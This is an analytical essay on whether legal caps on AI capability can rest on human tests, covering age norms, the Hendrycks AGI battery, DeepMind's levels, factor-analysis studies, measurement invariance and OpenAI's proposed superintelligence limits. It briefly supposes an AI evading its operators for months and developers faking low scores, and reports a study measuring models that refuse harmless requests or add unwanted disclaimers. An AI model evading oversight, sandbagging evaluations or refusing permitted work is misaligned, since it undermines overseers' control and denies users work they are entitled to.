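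With a model, the same inference goes wrong in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro scored between three- and six-year-olds on picture puzzles, but it scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions from 30 disciplines. If an official assigned an age of four to the puzzle result and 20 to the MMMU result, the average would be 12. A real 12-year-old would find the puzzles easy and fail the college questions, so the average would overstate the model's ability on the first test and understate it on the second. Pearson also warns that age equivalents should never be averaged. The profile is even more uneven at the top, where there is no age to assign. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that the average person can't solve at any age.

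A seven-year-old is fairly harmless because almost all of the child's abilities are limited, including the ones nobody tests. An AI system that gets lost in a maze may still be able to write working malware. An age limit may therefore fail to make a system as harmless as a child, even if its supporters don't need the age to be precise.

A legislature could instead set a separate age limit for each ability, which would at least avoid the averaging. If it worried about manipulation, for instance, it could limit a system's grasp of false beliefs to that of a seven-year-old. But an age limit would add nothing for the skills that worry legislators most, such as breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens. The average seven-year-old can't do either at all, so a limit at that level would have the same effect as banning the skill outright.

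## A test battery built on a theory of human intelligence

An age limit fails because a machine's abilities don't rise together as a child's do. A regulator could instead test a system on each of the main human mental abilities and record how many it has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed scale of this kind. The paper has more than 30 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who has written widely on the theory of intelligence behind the scale.

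"A Definition of AGI" defines the term as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill also says "match or exceed", but doesn't specify which people or which tasks. The paper's test battery specifies both, so the department the bill would create could adopt it by regulation.

### Ten abilities with ten points each

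The battery rests on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. They and others developed it through factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people, see which scores rise and fall together, and look for a smaller number of underlying abilities, called factors, that would explain the pattern. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes mentally, vocabulary and history probably share a factor. CHC theory arranges the factors in layers, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as scanning a picture for a target at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this design.

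Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a tenth of the total:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
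| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
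| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, finding a hidden rule is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind two each, and planning and adaptation one each. To test adaptation, the examiner asks the test-taker to sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and says only whether each choice is right. The test-taker has to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 missed the adaptation point and two of the four points for finding a hidden rule.

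The memory storage tests measure whether a system can recall yesterday's conversation, the plot of a film it saw last weekend, or a formatting rule someone taught it earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. Developers compensate by adding old material to each new conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because it uses a strong ability to make up for a missing one, and they argue that it fails on work that takes days or weeks.

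A grader awards these points by deciding whether the system can do each kind of task, using the best tests available at the time, so they are not percentiles, and two graders may disagree. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5 a score of 58 when the paper came out, while the paper now gives 57. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus would lose two points, and a deaf professor would lose most of the ten for auditory processing. A law that banned systems scoring 100 would therefore set its limit above the level of many well-educated adults.

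Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition lists no scores for 2026 models. The total has almost certainly risen, since leading models now come close to adults on children's picture puzzles and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median player. In a note to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper that proposed the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

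The battery also has a low ceiling. GPT-5 already scores the full ten points in mathematics, so a system that proves new theorems would get the same score. A regulator could use the battery to tell when a system reaches the human level, but not how far it exceeds that level.

### DeepMind's percentile levels

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels that compare systems with people more directly, based on the share of skilled adults a system can match. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a "competent" system as performing at the 50th percentile or better, an "expert" one at the 90th, and an "exceptional" one at the 99th. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places the chess computer Deep Blue at the 99th-percentile level as a narrow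 system and shows that no general system had yet reached the competent level.

Legislators could easily write a ban on general systems above the expert level, but it would be hard to apply because the framework has no test for its levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates rival definitions of AGI, notes that the framework sets requirements for future tests but has no formal procedure for choosing them or revising the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing all systems into narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality instead.

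DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a usable test. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. It leaves out speed, because speed depends partly on hardware, and recommends measuring it separately. Examiners would give the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI system and to a large sample of adults. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

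The sample would represent all adults with at least a high-school education, rather than the "skilled adults" of 2023, and this change can greatly affect a system's percentile. An AI system that translates Japanese as well as the median professional translator is at the 50th percentile of people with that skill. It would be above the 99th percentile of American high-school graduates, since very few of them can translate Japanese. A cap at the 90th percentile would allow the system under the 2023 standard and ban it under the newer one.

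Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier batteries, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own paper has no such comparisons yet, and its sample profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests are also scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell and Kelly announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

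### Capping the average, the maximum or the minimum

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile alongside its total, and DeepMind's framework is also built around profiles. But a capability cap needs a rule for deciding from ten scores whether a system exceeds it, and the choice of rule matters a lot when profiles are uneven. In the table below, A, B and C are invented systems with the same total. A and B have opposite profiles, and C's ten scores are all equal.

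| | A | B | C | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory | 10 each | 2 each | 6 each | 4 to 10 |
| Memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing, speed | 2 each | 10 each | 6 each | 0 to 6 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Average rule: banned if the total is above 55 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Maximum rule: banned if any ability is above 8 | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
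| Minimum rule: banned if every ability is at least 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

The three rules disagree about C, but they all treat A and B alike because none of them depends on which abilities are strong. A might help someone design a weapon, while B, which is strong in vision, hearing and memory, might run a surveillance network. A legislature that feared only one of these uses would have to name the abilities it wanted to limit.

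A maximum rule suits dangers that a single strong ability can cause on its own. Applied to broad abilities, it would ban far too many systems, including GPT-5 for being good at mathematics and reading. A limit on the dangerous skill would be more precise. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI", which can create new pathogens, and "cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and point out that such systems could arrive before AGI does.

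A minimum rule suits the fear that AI could do without people altogether. A system that has to run a company or evade its operators for months will probably fail if it can't remember last week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a formal version of this rule. Let F_f be a system's worst score on any of the test batteries for a family of abilities f, and let θ_f be the threshold for that family. The system reaches a given level only if

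F_f ≥ θ_f for every family f

along with some requirements for robustness. As a legal cap, this would be easy to evade. A developer could leave out hearing, and the system would stay legal however capable it was otherwise. Customers could then connect ordinary speech-recognition software.

Capping the average makes most sense for harms that grow with the number of things a system can do, such as job losses. But an average can hide a crippling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 overall with zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. The total also depends on the weights, and they acknowledge that theirs are one choice among many. If memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 51. If memory storage were left out, the total would rise to 63. A cap at 60 would allow or ban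 the same model depending on the weight given to memory storage. A developer could also lower the total by making a system respond slowly, without reducing its other abilities.

### Whether models have a general ability

The choice among these rules would matter less if models that were good at one thing were reliably good at everything else. People who do well on one mental test do tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor typically explains 40 to 50 percent of the variance in people's scores. If models had a similar factor, a regulator could estimate it from a few tests and cap it.

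To look for one, researchers treat each model as a test-taker. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author as DeepMind's new framework, found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor, although a second method found the same three factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but were worse at predicting text, so a change can improve one ability while harming another.

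Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single general factor explained about 66 percent of the variance, more than in people. Several later studies also found one dominant dimension. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes one of these studies, by Ruan and colleagues, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares models from different periods.

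| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by one general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80%, by the main dimension |
| Krakauer, 2023 to 2025 | 19 | 5 | 90%, by the main dimension |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92%, by the main dimension |
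| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64%, by the main dimension |

These results support a single score better than they support the battery's ten abilities. Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four CHC groups: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. The models' scores did not fit this human structure. Apart from the general factor, Ilić and Gignac found only one group, which combined reading with knowledge. They did not test vision, short-term memory or speed, so other human abilities might still appear in a fuller set of tests. But the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues assumes a structure that researchers found in people, and that structure did not appear in models in the largest of these studies.

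A dominant factor can also appear without any general ability behind it. Among children aged 4 to 14, vocabulary and long-jump distance rise together, because both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds, they would be almost unrelated. Statisticians remove the effect of a third quantity s, such as age, from the correlation between x and y with the formula

r = (r_xy − r_xs × r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²))

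If vocabulary and jumping correlate at 0.73 and each correlates with age at 0.85, the two correlate at only 0.03 among children of the same age.

Size may affect language models' test scores the way age affects people's. A larger model trained on more text learns more law and more algebra, even if knowing one doesn't help with the other. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in these studies largely reflects size. When Kearns accounted for size in an analysis of scores from the same leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted better.

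However, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) can't be the whole explanation. It correlated at 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor. If every test correlated with it that strongly, the average correlation among models of equal size would still be 0.62 under the formula. But parameter counts don't reflect how much text or computation a developer used, so a measure of scale that included those could explain more.

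Krakauer gives other reasons why models' scores might rise together. Companies train on much of the same internet text, they tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. None of this requires a general ability like the one psychologists propose in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor across 156 models, even though people and models failed at different parts of the same tests.

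If the factor mostly reflects scale, capping it would be a roundabout way to limit computation, which a compute threshold does directly. Developers could also break the correlation between abilities on purpose, as they could with IQ scores. The correlation may already be weakening, since in Krakauer's figures the main dimension's share fell from 92 to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived. But the later figure comes from only four models, and a similar result could arise by chance.

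The word "general" causes confusion. In psychology, general intelligence is what makes people's scores on different tests rise and fall together, and it exists among people of low ability as well as high. Gignac and Szodorai, in *Defining Intelligence*, propose using "artificial general intelligence" in the same way, for what a system's performances on different tasks have in common. Under their definition, a weak system could have general intelligence, so a statute that banned AGI without defining it would leave room to argue that the ban covers weak systems.

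### The case for the battery and its critics

Hendrycks and colleagues designed the battery to stop people from changing the standard whenever AI masters something new. It tests basic abilities that people take for granted, so it can reveal gaps that a set of very hard exam questions would miss. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but a model can answer graduate-level questions without remembering anything from the day before. The battery specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can reword a question or write a new one. A system that has only learned a published dataset should get no credit for it.

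Flexibility in choosing examples and grading answers is useful in research but would cause trouble in court. A company accused of exceeding a cap could hire its own grader, choose easier or harder examples, and report a different total. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders will differ, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. A regulator would need fixed questions and a marking guide, and would have to keep the questions out of training data. It would also have to choose a language and a culture, since the examples are in English and some depend on local knowledge.

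A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, argues that the battery misses something important that most twelve-year-olds have, though nobody has a precise name for it. The writer had a model make a change, then asked whether it was a good idea, and the model replied that it absolutely was not. The post compares this to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. Hendrycks and colleagues could add a test for this kind of judgement, but they would first have to define it and decide how many of the 100 points it was worth.

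## Does a score mean the same in a model as in a person?

IQ tests, licensing exams, age norms and the ten-ability battery all set their human level by how people perform. A legal limit at that level makes sense only if the same score reflects the same ability in a machine as in a person, a condition called measurement invariance. Several groups have tested this directly, but most used personality and attitude questionnaires, which have no right answers, so their results are only indirectly relevant to a limit on ability. There is less research on ability tests, and its results are more mixed.

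### Questions worded in opposite directions

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 29 psychological scales and tasks to 56 language models, ten of them commercial. Five of the scales come from a 300-question personality inventory that 20,993 people had already answered. The other 24 measure willingness to take risks, using questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The comparison group for these 24 was 1,507 people.

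The main analysis relies on reversed statements, which psychologists include in good questionnaires as a precaution. On the neuroticism scale, an anxious person would agree with some statements, such as "I worry about things", and a calm person would agree with the reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". People who answer according to their own character will tend to agree with one kind and disagree with the other, while people who agree with everything, whatever it says, will agree with both.

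This makes it possible to separate two influences on the answers. Let θ be the test-taker's level of the trait, b the response bias (a tendency towards one end of the answer scale regardless of the statement), and m the midpoint of the scale. Apart from noise,

average on ordinary items = θ + b

average on reversed items = (2m − θ) + b

The trait is therefore m plus half the difference between the two averages, and the bias is half their sum, minus m. Suppose answers run from 1 to 5, so the midpoint m is 3. A person who averages 4 on the worry statements and 2 on the calm ones has a trait level of 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 and a bias of (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had contained only the worry statements, both would have scored 4 and appeared equally neurotic.

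With many test-takers, the covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias b minus the variance of the trait θ. The correlation between the averages is therefore negative if test-takers differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five personality traits, Meyer and colleagues found correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, where r is the correlation, which gives 9 to 16 percent in people and 81 to 90 percent in models. Ranking people by their neuroticism scores therefore mostly ranks them by neuroticism, while ranking models by the same scores mostly ranks them by how far they lean towards one end of the answer scale.

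These shares describe differences between models, so if all the models had much the same personality, even a modest bias would make the shares high. The commercial models were no more biased than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the 46 downloadable models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Five of the 56 models gave the same numerical answer to every question, and leaving them out lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74.

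Psychologists often estimate a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how well the items agree with one another, but this check would have missed the problem. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas ran from 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as good to excellent. On balanced scales they fell to around zero or below. An official who put an alpha of 0.95 into the formula for the standard error of measurement would get a reassuringly narrow band around a score that mostly reflected a habit of answering the same way regardless of what the items said.

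The risk tasks had the same weakness. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear risk-seeking. Ability tests are less vulnerable to this bias because they have right answers. On a four-option exam with the correct answers spread evenly, a model that always picks A gets 25 percent. Response bias therefore can't explain why GPT-5.6 scored 136 on an IQ test, and Meyer and colleagues do not suggest that it could. They leave open whether the problem is the questionnaires, which contain statements like "I like to go to parties", or whether models have no stable dispositions to measure.

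### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones. On their account, a psychological test includes both its questions and a set of equations linking each answer to the trait being measured. The publisher estimates those equations from a sample of people. AI systems don't belong to the population that the sample represents, so the equations may not hold for them.

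Similar averages in models and people would not show that the equations hold for both. On one widely used inventory, people average between 2.89 and 3.66 on the five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle, because the examiner flips the scores on reversed items before adding them up. Sühr and colleagues want evidence from tests that the claim could easily have failed, such as comparing factor loadings.

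Their worked example is one statement from that inventory, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things," which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement has a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so open-mindedness explains 0.60², or 36 percent, of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave the inventory to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6 percent of the variation. GPT-4's answers to the statement were about as closely related to neuroticism (0.24) as to open-mindedness.

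The example's weak point is that 100 runs of one model are not much like 100 people. People differ in lasting ways, while the runs differ mainly because the model picks its words partly at random. One person who filled in the inventory 100 times might not reproduce the five traits either. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that invariance also failed when they had models answer in the character of different people. Meyer and colleagues' study is stronger on this point because it counts each model as one respondent.

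*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) offers some evidence that scores can be comparable. It compared real people's answers to a personality inventory with those of models imitating them. Given only demographic details, some models imitated people well enough to achieve configural invariance, the weakest form of invariance, in which the same questions group together into the same traits. But configural invariance doesn't require the loadings or intercepts to match, and a capability cap would apply to the model's own performance rather than to its imitation of a person.

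*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that the standard is too strict because even comparisons between groups of people often fail invariance tests. It also calls such tests irrelevant to whether a model can simulate a personality. This is a reasonable defence of simulation research, but it is less useful to a legislature. If a questionnaire can't safely compare two human populations, comparing people with software requires more evidence.

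### Answers and behaviour

A test could fail the invariance condition and still be useful if its scores predicted what models do. Jung and colleagues, whose sexism questionnaire ranked models roughly backwards, also tested racism and morality. The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as theory and human studies predict, and rewording the questions changed most models' answers about as much as it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers far more. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19 percent of its answers to the sexism questions.

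The questionnaire scores matched the models' behaviour less well. To measure racial bias, the researchers had models recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving to the same city. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire but steer the two groups further apart. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people set off a model's safety training, while an ordinary request for a reference letter or help finding a flat does not. An official who checked only whether the questionnaires agreed with one another would have approved them.

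The questionnaires may have failed because they ask about human concerns. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests that explanation with 300 new items about model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Then 151 people and a panel of AI judges rated the models' replies to ordinary requests.

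The people and the AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, so there were real differences to predict. But the questionnaire barely predicted the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 and a 95 percent interval whose upper limit was 0.18. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored as far less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, but the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though the questionnaire still did little to predict how many words a model wrote.

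Writing the items specifically for models was therefore not enough. But both studies compare a model's answers about itself or its opinions with its conduct. In an ability test, the examiner sets a problem and checks the solution, so the score is based on a sample of the conduct in question.

### Whether the same questions are hard

If an ability test works the same way in models and people, the questions that people find hard should also be the ones that models find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, checked this with 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on four exams whose questions real students had already tried. They estimated each question's difficulty for models with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

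P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50 percent. The researchers then correlated the questions' difficulties for models with their difficulties for students.

| Exam | Correlation with difficulty for students | Of the third that students find hardest, share that over 90% of models solve | Of the third that students find easiest, share that most models fail |
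|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

Much of the poor medical result may be a ceiling effect. At least 90 percent of the models solved the same 76 percent of the medical questions, which leaves few questions to rank by difficulty and by itself pulls the correlation towards zero. The last column favours the exams, because models as a group hardly ever failed questions that students found easy. The differences on these four exams are mostly questions that students found hard and models found easy.

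In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) reduced the ceiling problem by recording how much probability a model gave to the right answer, instead of whether it answered correctly. They tested 18 downloadable models on 1,053 questions from American school assessments and Cambridge reading exams. Correlations with students' results ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 on the easiest Cambridge level, but were mostly weak in American history and economics. For some history questions written for nine- and ten-year-olds, the correlations were negative, meaning that those models tended to give the right answer more probability when more children got it wrong. Larger models distributed probability across the answer options more like students distributed their choices, but size had no clear effect on the correlations.

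Other studies also report mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found weak positive correlations between human and model difficulty on a set of school science questions, but mostly no correlation or a negative one on MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects. Some of its human measures are experts' opinions of difficulty, which are less convincing than students' results. According to the more favorable summary in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varies widely by subject and test.

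A correlation across a whole exam is still an indirect check. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used the method exam boards use to find questions that are unfair to one sex or ethnic group. For each question, they compared students and chatbots who had done equally well on the rest of the test. If invariance held, the two groups would have the same chance of getting that question right. If their chances differ, the question shows differential item functioning.

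They tested six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 20 runs each. On the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, the stricter of their two statistical methods flagged 10 of the 40 questions. On a school chemistry test, it flagged 10 of 22, and the looser method flagged 17. The 120 runs come from only six systems, so they provide less information than 120 separate test-takers would, and some of the flags may not recur with other chatbots. But many of the gaps between students and chatbots are very large. On one chemistry question, 92 percent of the students and 48 percent of the chatbot runs were correct. On another, 48 percent of the students and 98 percent of the runs were correct.

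| Chemistry questions | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |
| The four flagged as easier for chatbots | 46% | 89% |
| The six flagged as easier for students | 85% | 50% |

The two groups look about equal on the whole test, but a regulator who happened to write more questions like the four would conclude that the chatbots were far above the students, or far below them with more questions like the six. The choice of questions matters much less among students of equal ability, because swapping one good chemistry question for another of the same difficulty gives nearly the same ranking. An older comparison found an extreme version of the pattern in a single model. *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations* (2024) reports that GPT-4o got ten of 31 questions right every time and scored 20 percent or less on six others, while students' results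 on the individual questions were spread fairly evenly between 16 and 83 percent.

Translation also changes which questions are hard for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to translated tests and found that 48 percent of the items in a mathematics set and 32 percent in a general-knowledge set differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. If a statute specified an English test, a company could sell a system that scored under the limit in English but over it in Spanish.

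Low scores can mislead too, and this is the more serious error when the law is meant to keep capable systems off the market. Lin describes a model that reasoned soundly but failed a theory-of-mind test because it committed to an answer only when nearly certain. The same model might have passed with a different instruction.

### Replies to the validity objection

The most conventional reply is to validate a human test for models, as psychologists do when they use a test in a new country. Researchers would give the test to many models, measure the same models on real tasks, such as completing freelance projects or breaking into computer systems, and check whether models with higher test scores also do better on those tasks. Attitude tests failed when Jung and colleagues tried this, but ability tests may well pass, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

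Sühr and colleagues warn against counting that agreement as proof. If nobody has shown that the other benchmarks measure intelligence, agreement with them doesn't show that a new test measures it, and all the scores may simply reflect a model's size and the amount of its training data.

Even if a test is validated for models, that might not justify using a human score as their legal limit. Suppose that people with an IQ of 130 can complete 80 percent of a set of office projects, while models with an IQ of 130 complete 30 percent. The test could still rank the models perfectly. But a legislature that wanted to stop models at the level of those people would have to set the limit well above 130, and base the figure on the models' project results rather than on human norms.

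Sühr and colleagues prefer new tests built for models from the start. Experimenters can control what a model is trained on and begin every session afresh, which psychologists can't do with people. But the position paper also describes unsolved problems, including the choice of norm group. A popular leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from the same few originals, and nobody knows what a representative sample would be. Testing the norm group for the latest Wechsler adult scale took almost a year, and the leading AI companies replace their models more than once in that time.

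*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes describing each version of a system with a profile of traits, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can sway it. Such a profile could help a hospital decide how closely to supervise a system. But it would not work as a capability cap, because a system far beyond human ability might have an excellent profile.

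*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tests cultural values by having models choose between two defensible actions, and it aims only to rank the models consistently. The ranking of the 20 models held up when the researchers changed the role or the topic, and the ranking of the 11 they tested further also held up in Russian and at a second randomness setting. The scores themselves, however, could move by more than 20 percent of the scale. A stable ranking is enough for comparing products, but a legal cap needs a fixed number, and a shift that large could move a system across it. A law could instead ban the top tenth of models, but it would then ban some every year, even if all of them were harmless.

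New tests also have no human level until people take them. Once people do, using the scores in law again means comparing people and models on one scale, and someone has to show that the scale works the same way for both.

The last reply is that a legal limit doesn't require the score to measure anything. A statute could forbid systems that score above a stated number on a stated test, and treat that number only as a cutoff. Lawmakers already set a voting age of 18 without assuming that everyone matures at that age, and compute thresholds without assuming that computation is intelligence. Under such a statute, a company couldn't defend itself by showing that the test lacked construct validity, because the limit wouldn't depend on the test measuring intelligence.

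This reply answers the strict form of the objection, but it leaves open whether systems above the line are in fact much more likely to be dangerous than systems below it. The line is useful only if they are, because a cap is meant to keep dangerous or uncontrollable systems from being built or released. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are dangerous, and that 8 of them score above the line, along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Inspectors who audited those 26 systems would find 8 dangerous ones, which may be well worth the effort, but a ban on the same 26 would forbid 18 harmless systems and still permit two dangerous ones.

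The comparison with a voting age is also limited because a developer can fake a low IQ score, while nobody can change their age. A limit on computation is harder to evade than an IQ limit, since a developer who uses less computation will usually end up with a weaker model. If developers fake low scores, a link between scores and danger that held before the law was passed might not hold afterwards.

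A cutoff that isn't tied to human scores also removes the reason for choosing a human test. If lawmakers pick the number because systems above it are dangerous, human scores don't matter, and a test of breaking into computers will probably predict break-ins better than an IQ test.

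## OpenAI's proposal to limit AI relative to people, and the scales offered for it

Lawmakers don't need a test with human norms to set a limit based on danger. OpenAI would still compare AI with people, but without a human test. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits for superintelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold.

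Under this plan, a company would stop at the first limit, show that its safeguards were good enough, and continue to the next. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could also loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. If people's capability includes what they can do with an AI assistant, the limit would rise as AI improves, as it could under the bills in Congress.

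The proposal contains no number. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Faisal adds that they don't mention government. Downes calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since they do make passing the first threshold conditional on people still being able to monitor what the models do, but companies can't stop at a threshold if they don't know where it is.

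They do name a scale. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

### How well a model predicts text

A company trains a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text, repeatedly guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and science problems, and the training process rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model guesses at the end of the first stage, on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens to guess, then

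loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities for two models, it works out like this:

| Next token | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loss | 2.07 | 1.54 |
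| Perplexity | 7.9 | 4.6 |

Lower is better on both measures. A perplexity of 4.6 means the second model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

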